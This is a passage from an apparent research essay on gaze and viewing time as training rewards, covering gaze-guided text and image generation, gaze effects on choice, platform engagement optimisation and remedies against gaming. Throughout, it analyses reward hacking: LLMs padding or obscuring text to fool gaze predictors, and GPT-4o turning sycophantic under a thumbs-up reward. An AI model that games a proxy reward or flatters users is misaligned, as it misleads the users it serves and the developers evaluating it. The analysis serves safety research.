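The predictors in GazeReward were trained on gaze data from people reading ordinary English, so their errors are likely to be largest on text unlike that. Suppose an LLM repeats a list of long chemical names ten times. A reader would recognise the repetition and skip most of it, but a predictor that has rarely seen such a list might keep assigning each name a long reading time. Predicted gaze would then go up while people looked away, so the reward would no longer track even real gaze, which is itself only a proxy for what the developer wants.

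GazeReward offers some protection because its gaze predictions are only an input to a reward model that learns from stated preferences. To exploit those predictions, an LLM would have to produce text whose predicted reading times resemble those of preferred answers. Galliamov and colleagues saw no collapse in quality when they trained LLMs against a reward model of this kind. But their runs converged within about 30 steps, and the separate reward model that scored the results may have the same flaws as the one used in training.

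Predicted gaze also makes heavy optimisation much easier, because a predictor can score answers without anyone reading them. In the best-of-n example, usefulness fell well below its starting point with 100,000 candidates. At 15 seconds per answer, recording real gaze on all of them would take about 417 hours of reading for a single prompt.

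## Steering where people look and what they choose

Padding, obscure wording and red warning triangles raise a gaze reward only if they make real people look longer. Researchers have tested whether generated text and images can change people's gaze as intended, although they steered the generators directly instead of training them on gaze. Psychologists have also tested whether looking at something for longer makes people more likely to choose it. If it does, a gaze reward could also influence the stated choices that developers usually rely on to tell whether a system has improved.

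### Text that people read slowly or quickly

Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, used a gaze predictor to steer an LLM while it wrote. At each step, the LLM proposes several ways to continue the text, and the predictor estimates the first-pass reading time of each. This is the time the eyes spend on a word before they first leave it, added up over the words. The software then gives each continuation a score:

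$$\text{score} = \log P + wG$$

P is the probability that the LLM assigns to the continuation, G is the predicted reading time compared with the average, and w is the gaze weight, which the user sets. A positive w favours text that takes longer to read, and a negative w favours text that takes less time.

Suppose an LLM can continue a sentence with "tired" or "exhausted". "Tired" has a log probability of −1.0 and a predicted reading time 0.3 standard deviations below average. "Exhausted" has a log probability of −1.6 and a predicted reading time 0.6 standard deviations above average. If predicted reading time has a weight of zero, the LLM writes "tired". With a weight of 2, "tired" scores −1.6 and "exhausted" scores −0.4, so the LLM writes "exhausted".

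The LLM was Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, and it needed no extra training. The predictor was trained on data from 107 native English speakers reading text written by LLMs. On texts outside its training data, it explained 35.5 per cent of the variation in reading times, compared with 31.4 per cent for a simple formula based only on word length and frequency.

The researchers had the LLM write six short stories three times each, with weights of −2, 0 and 2. One story is about a woman who always comes second until she finally wins something. In the version with a weight of −2, she "had come in second place", and with a weight of 2, she is "the perpetual bridesmaid, the perpetual runner-up". Twelve native speakers and 12 fluent non-native speakers each read one version of every story while a laboratory eye tracker recorded them. Their average first-pass reading times per word were:

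| Readers | Weight −2 | Weight 0 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 79 ms | 90 ms | 120 ms |
| Non-native speakers | 117 ms | 130 ms | 178 ms |

The averages are this low because they include skipped words, which count as zero. For native speakers, a weight of 2 raised the time per word by a third, but a weight of −2 lowered it by only an eighth. Säuberli and colleagues explain that a text can always be made harder, but there is a limit to how easy it can get.

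Both groups found the stories harder as the weight increased, especially the non-native speakers, but their interest ratings hardly changed in either group. A reward for first-pass reading time per word would still have counted the slowest stories as a large improvement.

The method works mainly by choosing longer and less familiar words. Controlling for each word's length and the share of native speakers who know it eliminated the extra 30 ms for native speakers and left 8 of the 48 ms for non-native speakers, possibly because they encountered many unknown words. A word list might therefore produce most of the predictor's effect here.

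The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the study used only 24 readers, six stories and one LLM. The slower stories also had fewer words, so the time people spent on a whole story probably rose by less than a third. Weights beyond ±3 sometimes produced very repetitive text. At a weight of 5, one story broke down into a long chain of hyphenated words, perhaps because the system was exploiting the predictor's errors. Nobody read that version with an eye tracker, so it isn't known whether it would have held anyone's gaze.

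### Pictures that draw the eye to a chosen spot

For images, the predictor is usually a saliency model, which produces a map that is bright where it estimates people will look. Early saliency models from the late 1990s used features such as colour and contrast, and later ones learned from recordings of people viewing pictures. Aberman and colleagues (2022) used such a model to edit photos so that distracting objects stood out less. For example, the software can dull a bright sign in the background until the model predicts that people will look at it less.

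In *GazeFusion*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to generating images. They started with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model that turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a text prompt. They added a network that takes a saliency map as a second input, and trained it on 282,000 photos. For each photo, the system received a noisy copy, a text description and the saliency map, and learned to predict the added noise. A user can enter a prompt and a map, and the system produces a picture that should attract viewers' gaze where the map is bright.

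Twenty people looked at 150 generated images for five seconds each while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. For GazeFusion's images, the correlation between intended and actual gaze patterns was 0.78. It was 0.47 for a generator that received boxes showing where to put each object, and 0.21 for one that received only the prompt. On a larger set of 5,000 GazeFusion images, the saliency model predicted a correlation of 0.84, close to the 0.78 measured with real viewers.

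The test was fairly easy, because the maps came from real photos of the scenes in the prompts. When a user draws a map that doesn't suit the prompt, GazeFusion can produce distorted pictures, such as a baby bear with a disfigured face. Steering attention can also change what a picture shows. When the researchers asked for two people chatting and made one of them brighter on the map, the system showed that person facing the camera and the other from behind, out of focus.

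Zhang and colleagues measured image quality automatically and didn't ask viewers which pictures they liked. Their viewers had no task, and people look at pictures differently when they are searching for something. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is now several generations old, but there seems to be no comparable test of a newer image generator with real viewers.

### Does longer viewing change what people choose?

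People look more at the option they are about to choose, as Papadopoulos and colleagues found with AI-generated images. But this may only mean that people look at what they already favour. To find out whether looking also affects the choice, an experimenter has to control how long people look at each option.

Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003), in *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, did this with faces. Participants first rated computer-generated faces for attractiveness, and the researchers paired faces with nearly equal ratings. The two faces then took turns on the screen, one for 900 ms at a time and the other for 300 ms. Afterwards, participants chose one of them:

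| Where the faces appeared | Rounds | Participants chose | Longer-shown face chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right, eyes following | 2 | the more attractive face | 51.2% |
| Left and right, eyes following | 6 | the more attractive face | 59.0% |
| Left and right, eyes following | 12 | the more attractive face | 59.2% |
| Top and bottom, eyes following | 6 | the more attractive face | 60.2% |
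| Left and right, eyes on the centre | 6 | the more attractive face | 49.8% |
| Both in the centre | 6 | the more attractive face | 45.8% |
| Left and right, eyes following | 6 | the rounder face | 51.8% |

When both faces appeared in the centre, participants saw each for as long as before but, if anything, preferred the one shown for less time. Shimojo and colleagues concluded that moving the eyes towards a face helps to create a preference for it. They describe a loop in which looking at something makes people like it more, which in turn makes them look at it more. The evidence that eye movements are necessary is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect, because the last three rows come from groups of only 10 people.

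A later study, *Facilitating animacy perception by manipulating stimuli exposure time*, confirmed the main result. Participants preferred the face shown for longer in 57.0 per cent of choices (95 per cent confidence interval 54.7 to 59.4), and viewing time again made no difference when they chose which face was rounder. But in one Japanese experiment, longer viewing had no overall effect on which faces people preferred.

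In 2008, Armel, Beaumel and Rangel used the same timings with snacks. Their 60 participants had not eaten for four hours and knew they would get to eat one of the snacks they chose. They picked the left-hand snack 7.3 percentage points more often when it was shown for longer than the right-hand one, compared with when it was shown for less time. They therefore chose the longer-shown snack about 53.7 per cent of the time, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance.

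The effect reversed with foods that people disliked. In a second experiment, 105 people chose between foods such as Spam and baby food, knowing that the researchers would encourage them to eat one of their choices. They chose the food shown for longer about 55.6 per cent of the time when choosing between foods they liked or felt neutral about, but only 46.5 per cent of the time between foods they disliked. Familiarity and a wish to please the experimenters do not easily explain this reversal. With art posters, people chose the one shown for longer about 54.9 per cent of the time.

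### How a longer look can tip a choice

The attentional drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich, Armel and Rangel published in 2010, offers an explanation for the reversal. It treats a decision as a running tally, R, that starts at zero. Positive values favour the left option and negative values the right. With the equation that Falandays and Spivey give in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements* (2020), the tally changes as follows:

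$$R_{t+1} = R_t + d\,(V_L - \theta V_R) + \varepsilon_t \quad \text{while looking left}$$

$$R_{t+1} = R_t - d\,(V_R - \theta V_L) + \varepsilon_t \quad \text{while looking right}$$

V_L and V_R are the values of the two options to the person, d sets the speed of the tally, and ε is random noise. The number θ, between 0 and 1, discounts the value of the option the person isn't looking at. If θ were 1, it would make no difference where they looked. People normally decide when the tally reaches an upper or lower limit. If they have to answer sooner, we can assume they choose whichever option is ahead.

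Suppose the left option is worth 5 and the right one 6, θ is 0.5 and d is 0.1 per second. Without noise, each second of looking left adds 0.1 × (5 − 0.5 × 6) = 0.2 to the tally. Each second of looking right subtracts 0.1 × (6 − 0.5 × 5) = 0.35. After six rounds of 1.2 seconds, as in the experiments, the results are:

| Viewing time per round | Change per round | Tally after six rounds | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
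| 600 ms left, 600 ms right | 0.12 − 0.21 = −0.09 | −0.54 | right |
| 900 ms left, 300 ms right | 0.18 − 0.105 = 0.075 | 0.45 | left |

The person chooses the left option, although it is less valuable, because they looked at it three times as long. With noise, the longer look makes this choice more likely but not certain. If the options are unpleasant, with the left worth −5 and the right −6, the signs flip and the longer look counts against the left option, even though it is the less unpleasant one.

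Looking also has a limited effect in the model. With these settings, the left option would still lose to a right option worth more than 7, even with the longer look on the left. All of these experiments used pairs of items that people had rated almost equally, so the results apply to choices where preferences are weak.

The model predicts the smallest effects for items that people feel neutral about, but in two of Armel and colleagues' three experiments the effect was particularly large for those items. The discount also seems to depend on whether people can still see the other option. In *Peripheral visual information halves attentional choice biases*, Eum, Dolbier and Rangel (2022) had 50 adults choose between two foods, with either both visible or only the one they were looking at. The bias was about half as large when both were visible. Chatbot answers shown one at a time might therefore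 be more prone to this bias than answers shown side by side.

### Moral questions and missing trials

In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze* (2015), Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues let participants look wherever they liked but controlled when they had to answer. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then saw two possible answers, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". The software had secretly picked one at random as the target. Once a participant had looked at the target for at least 750 ms and at the other answer for at least 250 ms, the answers disappeared and the participant had to choose.

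In one experiment, 20 people chose the target 58.2 per cent of the time (d = 1.06, calculated across participants). In a repeat with 21 others, who could also answer early, people chose the target in 55.4 per cent of the trials that the software interrupted (d = 0.62). Looking at the target may have made it more appealing. Alternatively, people may lean one way and then the other as they think, and the software may have interrupted them while they were leaning towards the target.

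Newell and Le Pelley raised a more basic objection in 2018, about the trials that the main analysis left out. In these trials, the person hadn't looked at both answers for long enough within three seconds, and the software asked for a choice anyway. Someone who already favours the other answer may only glance at the target, so leaving out these trials removes many of the cases in which people reject it.

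Excluding trials that time out can by itself make the timing appear to influence choices. Suppose the timing has no influence, and in 100 trials people favour the target 50 times and the other answer 50 times. If 20 of the trials in which they favour the other answer time out, 80 trials remain, and people choose the target in 50 of them, or 62.5 per cent.

Newell and Le Pelley repeated the experiment, and the effect on moral judgements disappeared when they counted every trial, although the timing did affect some perceptual judgements. Pärnamets and colleagues, on the other hand, had reported that their result held up with the timed-out trials included. Falandays and Spivey suspected that Newell and Le Pelley's participants had firmer opinions on the questions, which came from a different country. They therefore tested 56 students on 36 moral questions that had split a pilot group almost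 evenly:

| Trials on moral questions | Target chosen |
|---|---|
| Without time-outs | 62.7% |
| Time-outs only | 20.2% |
| All | 52.3% |

The fair estimate includes every trial, because the software picked the target at random. That estimate is 52.3 per cent, which makes the effect less than a fifth as large as it seems when the time-outs are left out. The effect was significant in a simple test (p = 0.007) but not in one that allowed for differences between people and between questions (p = 0.087).

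Looking and liking may influence each other. Falandays and Spivey built a version of the drift-diffusion model in which people also tend to keep looking at the option they currently favour, and it reproduced the general pattern of all three studies. Even so, the experiments with faces and foods are better evidence that looking affects choice, because a computer set the viewing times, so people's existing preferences couldn't determine them.

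### Stated preferences as a check on a gaze reward

Changing only how noticeable an option is can change what people choose. In *Relative Visual Saliency Differences Induce Sizable Bias in Consumer Choice*, Mormann, Navalpakkam and colleagues ran three experiments with real food choices. When people had to decide quickly, how much a food stood out affected their choices more than how much they liked it. The bias increased when people had other things to think about, and it was particularly strong when they had no clear favourite. People paid to compare AI outputs may also work quickly, and they often have to choose between outputs of similar quality.

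Suppose a developer trains an image generator on a gaze reward, then asks people to choose between its pictures and those of the original model. The new pictures are no better, but they attract more looks, and this alone wins them 55 per cent of the choices. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is half a percentage point, so the result would look like a small but very reliable improvement, and collecting more choices would only make the developer more confident in it.

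A reward model trained on these choices would score the eye-catching pictures about 0.2 higher, even if it never received any gaze data. This follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a 55 per cent preference corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20.

A clear win is more trustworthy than a narrow one because looking time has a limited effect on choice. In the experiments with faces, foods and posters, showing one option for three times as long raised its share of choices to about 60 per cent at most. The effect on ordinary comparisons is probably smaller, since people who choose freely usually divide their time more evenly. Papadopoulos and colleagues' participants, for example, spent only 8 per cent longer on the image they chose. If people chose the new pictures 75 per cent of the time, extra looking would be unlikely to explain it.

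There is no direct evidence on whether looking longer at a chatbot's answer makes people more likely to choose it. In a study by Säuberli and colleagues, readers spent longer on each word of the harder stories but didn't find them more interesting, which suggests that slow reading doesn't make a text more appealing. But they rated the stories one at a time rather than choosing between them. If people dislike an answer, looking at it for longer might even make them less likely to choose it, as happened with the disliked foods.

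Stated preferences are better evidence of quality than gaze. But if looking changes people's choices even slightly, those choices are not a fully independent check on a gaze reward. If people both look longer at the new outputs and prefer them, the developer has less evidence of an improvement than two independent measures would provide.

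## What happened when platforms optimised viewing time and user reactions

Video and social media platforms have optimised how long people stay and how they react for well over a decade, and on far more people than any eye-tracking study could include. They mostly use clicks, time on page and watch time, so their experience is only indirect evidence about gaze. Unlike gaze dwell time, viewing time keeps accumulating when nobody is watching. But it shares some of gaze's confounds, such as content length, and platforms have already seen the effects of optimising it.

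### Does time on a page reveal whether it was useful?

Kelly and Belkin tested this in *Display Time as Implicit Feedback* (2004). They gave laptops to seven PhD students and logged how the students used them for 14 weeks. Each week, the students went through a selection of the pages they had viewed, assigned each page to one of their own tasks, such as shopping or writing a dissertation, and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7. They rated 4,845 pages in total.

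Time on page was significantly related to usefulness for only one of the seven students, but it differed between tasks for five of them. One student kept pages open longer when reading the news than when shopping, and another spent longer on news pages than on job adverts. Habits also differed between students, as one kept pages open longer than the others at every level of usefulness.

The software on the students' laptops timed each page from when it opened until the student's next action, such as following a link. It sometimes crashed, so the researchers tried to fill the gaps with times from a server that handled the students' web traffic. For the 2,776 pages with both times, the two were almost uncorrelated (0.013), and the researchers discarded the server times. A developer who has only server logs may therefore be optimising something that has little to do with how long pages were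 on screen.

Seven people are too few to rule out a weak relationship, especially as one of them divided their pages among 33 tasks. Kelly and Belkin also acknowledge that earlier studies had generally found that people keep useful documents open longer, though most of those studies covered a single activity, such as reading news. In a 2006 follow-up, White and Kelly tested search algorithms that treated a document as relevant if it stayed open longer than a threshold, which they adjusted to the task, the user or both. According to *Personalizing Information Retrieval Using Task Features*, adjusting the threshold to the task improved the algorithms' performance. Time on page can therefore be informative if the system knows what the person is trying to do.

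### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube's recommendations used to favour videos that attracted clicks. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a video with a promising title and finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. A system that counts clicks treats this as a success, even if the fan leaves after a few seconds.

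In 2012, YouTube began to favour videos that kept people watching. It reported in *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012) that the number of views immediately fell by 20 per cent, but viewing time rose. The company took the extra viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. It also said that longer viewing gave video makers more opportunities to earn money, so it had a commercial reason to like the new measure whether or not viewers were happier.

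Watch time was probably still an improvement on clicks, because a misleading title can get someone to click more easily than it can keep them watching for ten minutes. But video makers adapted to it too. Some shortened their videos so that people would watch a larger share of them, and others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that changing the length wouldn't necessarily help, because it was optimising how much viewing time a video added to the whole session.

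YouTube later concluded that some watch time is worth little to the viewer, such as a late night of random videos that they regret. It began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people don't answer a survey about every video, so YouTube uses a model to predict the missing ratings.

Suppose 100 people watch two videos. They watch the first for 10 minutes each, and 40 of them would give it four or five stars. They watch the second for 6 minutes each, and 80 would give it four or five stars. The first has more watch time (1,000 minutes against 600), but the second has more valued watch time, which counts only the minutes watched by people who would give the video four or five stars (480 against 400). Length still affects the result. If 80 people had liked each video, the first would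 have had more valued watch time, by 800 minutes to 480.

YouTube keeps some survey answers out of the training data to check the model's predictions. This is a sensible test, but it can only measure accuracy for people who answer surveys, and viewers who don't answer may have different tastes.

Even accurate satisfaction ratings would not reliably identify misleading videos, because some people are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore also uses human evaluators to identify misleading videos, and recommends these less. Promoting quality does not always reduce watch time. When YouTube demoted sensational tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months, compared with unchanged recommendations.

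These figures all come from the company, which does not publish how much weight it gives each signal. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, disputes the claim that YouTube optimises for satisfaction and argues that it still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being.

### Why longer videos win

A video maker asked YouTube whether it is better if someone watches half of a five-minute video or three minutes of a ten-minute one. According to Tubefilter (2021), Cristos Goodrow, who worked on the recommendations, answered that it depends on which video the viewer finds more satisfying. A system that ranks videos by watch time alone would rank the ten-minute video higher, because three minutes is more than two and a half.

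Longer videos collect more viewing time even if people are no more interested in them, an effect called duration bias. *DVR* (Zheng, Yi and colleagues, 2022) measured it with data from WeChat Channels, a Chinese short-video service. Recommending the longest videos to everyone produced 73 per cent more watch time than recommending videos at random. The best of seven trained models, which had information about each user and video, produced 76 per cent more than random.

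Judged by watch time, the trained models had learned little beyond recommending long videos. Compared with random selection, the same model recommended only 8 per cent fewer videos that people gave up on within two seconds. Switching to the share of each video that people watch doesn't solve the problem, because that measure favours short videos, which are easier to finish.

The bias can also grow over time. Zhan, Pei and colleagues found in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) that Kuaishou, another Chinese video platform, increasingly showed people longer videos over 11 months. The system then learned from data in which long videos were even more common. This is a closed loop, although the system only chose among videos that people had made.

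Zhan and colleagues' correction compares each viewing with others of similarly long videos:

1. Sort all viewings by the length of the video and divide them into equally large groups.
2. Within each group, replace the watch time with its rank, the share of viewings that lasted no longer than this one.
3. Train a model to predict the rank from information about the user and the video.
4. Convert the predicted rank back into seconds, using the watch times in that group.

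In an invented example, there are five viewings in each of two groups:

| Rank within the group | Watch time, 10-second videos | Watch time, 60-second videos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 s | 3 s |
| 0.4 | 4 s | 8 s |
| 0.6 | 6 s | 20 s |
| 0.8 | 8 s | 35 s |
| 1.0 | 10 s | 55 s |

Watching for 8 seconds has a rank of 0.8 for a short video but only 0.4 for a long one, so the model learns that 8 seconds is a good result for a short video and a poor one for a long video.

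The fourth step restores much of long videos' advantage. If the model predicts a rank of 0.8 for a short video and 0.6 for a long one, these convert to 8 and 20 seconds, and a platform that ranks by seconds will recommend the long video. Zhan and colleagues intended this because they consider it natural for people to spend longer on longer videos and wanted to predict watch time more accurately. To find the more interesting video, a platform would have to stop after the third step and compare the ranks.

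Zhan and colleagues tested the full method for 24 hours on Kuaishou, with more than 15 million users in each group. Watch time was 0.746 per cent higher than with a model that predicted seconds directly. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. The correction helped the platform reach its goal, but the test did not show that people liked the videos more.

To compare videos, Zheng and colleagues take the watch time of each viewing, subtract the average for videos of similar length, and divide by the standard deviation. They don't convert the result back to seconds. An average viewing scores 0, whatever the length of the video. If people watch 60-second videos for 20 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 15 seconds, watching one for 35 seconds scores 1.

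Both methods assume that videos of different lengths are equally good on average. If creators put more care into longer videos, grouping by length removes a real difference in quality along with the bias. Watch time also can't exceed a video's length unless the viewer replays it, so someone who quite liked a 10-second video and someone who would have watched for another minute can both be recorded as watching for 10 seconds. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) describes a later method intended to estimate this missing interest, but still calls watch time a primary proxy for engagement.

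### Learning from what people do or what they say

In *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?* (2018), Zhao, Harper and colleagues compared explicit and implicit feedback on MovieLens, a film website run for research. They assigned 1,508 users at random to one of six recommenders and followed each user for a month. One recommender predicted star ratings. Another predicted positive actions, such as opening a film's details, adding it to a wish list or giving it at least four stars. A third combined both predictions and kept adjusting the balance between them according to how users responded.

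| | Ratings | Actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1 | 14.1 |
| Further pages of films browsed per user | 41.8 | 72.6 | 48.4 |
| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Average satisfaction score | 2.89 | 3.03 | 3.00 |

Predicting actions doubled the rate of positive actions, a substantial result in favour of engagement signals. But it also more than doubled the rate of negative ones, such as a low rating or a click on "not interested". People also browsed many more pages, and across the experiment, those who browsed more tended to be less satisfied. A website that measured success by page views would have counted the extra browsing as an improvement, although some users may have been browsing because they couldn't find anything they liked.

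Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the recommenders. With only about 60 answers per question for each recommender, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The comparison is also less clear-cut than the labels imply, because the positive actions include high ratings, which are explicit feedback.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a fourth recommender on a longer-term goal, favouring films that had been followed by another visit within a week. People didn't return significantly more often, and their opinions of the recommendations tended to be lower. A longer-term goal therefore doesn't necessarily bring a recommender closer to what users want.

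There is a case for trusting actions over ratings. Zhao and colleagues quote engineers at Netflix, who argued in 2012 that ranking by predicted ratings can leave out things members would want to watch but wouldn't rate highly. Someone may give a long historical drama five stars and still prefer a light comedy after work.

### What Twitter's ranking promoted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter, now called X. Its ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users then answered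 questions about all these tweets, which were shown in random order.

The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), and positive numbers mean that the algorithm's tweets scored higher than the most recent ones:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 SD |
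| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm than with a feed of the most recent tweets. But people preferred the algorithm's choices only very slightly overall, and they wanted its political tweets less, which suggests that time spent is not a reliable sign of what people want. The algorithm seems to have promoted angry political content that people responded to but said they didn't want to see.

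Milli and colleagues then built a third set for each user from the ten tweets that users said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's selection. However, most of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore leave people with a more one-sided view of politics.

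The audit can't show how much of this came from lingering, because the algorithm combined it with nine other signals. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The third set drew on only about 20 tweets per user, half of which the algorithm had already picked, so a platform that ranked all its tweets by stated preference might get different results.

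### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

An LLM can also learn to please people in ways that don't help them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon complained that the model had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI wrote that the new reward, along with other changes, had weakened the influence of the main reward signal. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

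A useful signal can make training favour flattery if its weight is too high. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main reward, but 2 points higher on a reward learned from users' thumbs ratings. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.6 lower overall (−1 + 0.2 × 2 = −0.6). At a weight of 0.6, it scores 0.2 higher, so training will favour it.

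OpenAI's tests before the release did not prevent the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but trials with a small number of users were positive and the company went ahead. These trials measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, so the trials partly repeated the training signal instead of checking it.

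OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and says that each change looked beneficial on its own but that the changes may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination. We therefore cannot say how sycophantic the thumbs reward alone would have made the model. Thumbs are also explicit feedback, so the case is not evidence that looking time would produce flattery. But as with Meta's hearts, asking users for their judgement did not prevent the developer from overoptimising it.

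### Selling attention in advertising

Advertisers already pay for estimates of gaze. For years they relied on viewability, which requires only that an advert could have been seen. Under the usual standard of the Media Rating Council, a US organisation that audits audience measurement, a display advert is viewable if at least half of its pixels are on screen for at least one second, even if nobody looks at it.

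Companies such as Lumen Research recruit panels of people who let the cameras in their phones or computers track their gaze as they browse. The companies use these recordings to train models that estimate how long people look at an advert, given its size, position and time on screen. The models can then assign an attention score to adverts that nobody on the panel has seen, so most of the gaze that advertisers buy is predicted rather than recorded.

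In 2025, the Media Rating Council and the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, published guidelines for measuring attention. The guidelines cover eye tracking, panels, surveys, device data such as scrolling, and physiological measures such as brain activity. Two companies can use such different methods that their scores for the same advert are not comparable.

Gaze has some connection with what people remember and buy. In a study published in 2000, Wedel and Pieters recorded people's eye movements as they paged through magazines. People remembered a brand better if they fixated more often on the brand name or picture in its advert, but fixations on the text did not help. An advert with a long text could therefore attract a lot of attention and do little to help people remember the brand. In 2009, Zhang, Wedel and Pieters found that the size and design of adverts in shops'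 promotional flyers affected sales partly by changing how long people looked at them.

This kind of evidence doesn't show that buying more attention will increase sales proportionally. Someone who needs a new washing machine will look at washing machine adverts for longer and is also more likely to buy one, whatever the adverts look like. To test whether attention itself leads people to buy, an advertiser would have to increase it for a randomly chosen group and compare their purchases with everyone else's.

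### How much of this applies to gaze

Eye tracking would avoid counting time when nobody is in the room, and some of Kelly and Belkin's negative result may be due to poor measurement. But the differences they found between tasks and between people would remain, because they affect gaze too.

A reward for total gaze dwell time has the same duration bias. A developer could correct it the same way, by comparing each answer only with others of similar length. Like a reward for time per word, this would stop padding from raising an answer's score, but obscure wording could still raise it.

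In one respect, watch time is a better sign of interest than gaze on a chatbot's answer. People scrolling through short videos can leave when they get bored, so staying is usually a choice, but someone who needs to know how to fill in a tax form has to keep reading even if the answer is badly written.

Recommenders also have less freedom than LLMs. They can promote the angriest available tweets but can't rewrite a calm one. YouTube's video makers had to guess what the algorithm rewarded and then make new videos. An LLM in reinforcement learning gets a score for every answer, so it could much more quickly find a weakness in looking time as a training signal.

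A shortage of gaze data currently limits how far developers can take this. Zhan and colleagues trained their Kuaishou model on about 1.2 billion viewings, whereas OneStop, a large dataset of eye movements during reading, has 360 readers. Gaze predictors and cameras in phones or smart glasses could remove that limit. Developers would also need a reason to keep people looking longer. A platform that sells advertising earns more when people stay, but a company that charges a monthly fee for its chatbot may do better if users find what they need and leave.

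## Design choices that limit gaming

If training rewards long looks, a chatbot can learn to hold users' gaze even when the company wants them to find what they need and leave. Some remedies correct the gaze data, while others limit how gaze can affect training. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from ratings, response times or simulations, so how well they would work for gaze is partly guesswork.

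### Comparing readers with themselves

A per-person baseline replaces a reader's time per word with the number of standard deviations it is above or below that reader's own average. Suppose Ana averages 0.40 seconds per word and Ben 0.60, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. If each spends 0.50 seconds per word on an answer, Ana scores +2 and Ben −2, because she read more slowly than usual and he read faster than usual.

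Baselines also stop a chatbot from raising its average dwell time by losing fast readers. In the earlier example, the average rose from 15 to 16.7 seconds when half the fast readers left. If the developer compares each reader's dwell time with that reader's own average, every reader in the example scores 0, so the average score stays at 0 no matter who leaves.

New users have no baseline, though, and existing users' baselines can change. If a chatbot's answers gradually get harder to read, each user's baseline rises too, and the scores no longer show the change. Developers could avoid this by measuring each person's baseline on a fixed set of texts, but few users would want to read them.

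When a developer compares how one person reads two answers, that person's general reading speed mostly cancels out. This may be why Chang and colleagues' random forest did no better when its inputs included which of the five most active workers had read a pair.

### Subtracting the expected reading time

To correct for length and difficulty, a developer can estimate how long an answer should take to read and reward only the difference. Suppose a reader normally needs 0.25 seconds per word, plus 0.5 seconds for each uncommon word:

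| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 60 | 100 |
| Uncommon words | 4 | 10 |
| Expected time | 15 + 2 = 17 s | 25 + 5 = 30 s |
| Recorded time | 20 s | 28 s |
| Recorded minus expected | +3 s | −2 s |

B has the longer recorded time, but A ranks higher after the correction. Padding no longer helps, because each extra word also raises the expected time.

Now suppose that A lists its steps in a muddled order, and the reader spent 6 of the 20 seconds going back to sort them out. With the steps in the right order, A would have taken 14 seconds and scored −3, so B would have won. The formula contains nothing about the order of steps, so it treats the 6 seconds as interest. In the notation used earlier, if C_u is a confound that the developer hasn't measured, a perfect correction for everything else still leaves

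$$G - \hat{G} = aQ + b_uC_u + \varepsilon$$

where Ĝ is the expected time. The weight b_u is as large as it was before.

Correcting gaze time for one confounder, such as answer length, can make it look much more trustworthy than it is. Suppose quality accounts for 1 unit of the variance in gaze time, length for 6 and muddled steps for 3, all independent of each other. Removing the effect of length raises the correlation between gaze time and quality from 0.32 to 0.50. This looks like an improvement when a developer tests it on existing answers, but an LLM trained on the corrected signal still gains as much from muddling its steps as it did before.

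The correction also adds a new way to game the reward, since text is now rewarded when people take longer to read it than the formula predicts. Leaving "that" out of the sentence about the hiker's dog lowers the predicted time by a quarter of a second, while readers spend longer on "was". More generally, short, common words arranged confusingly would score well.

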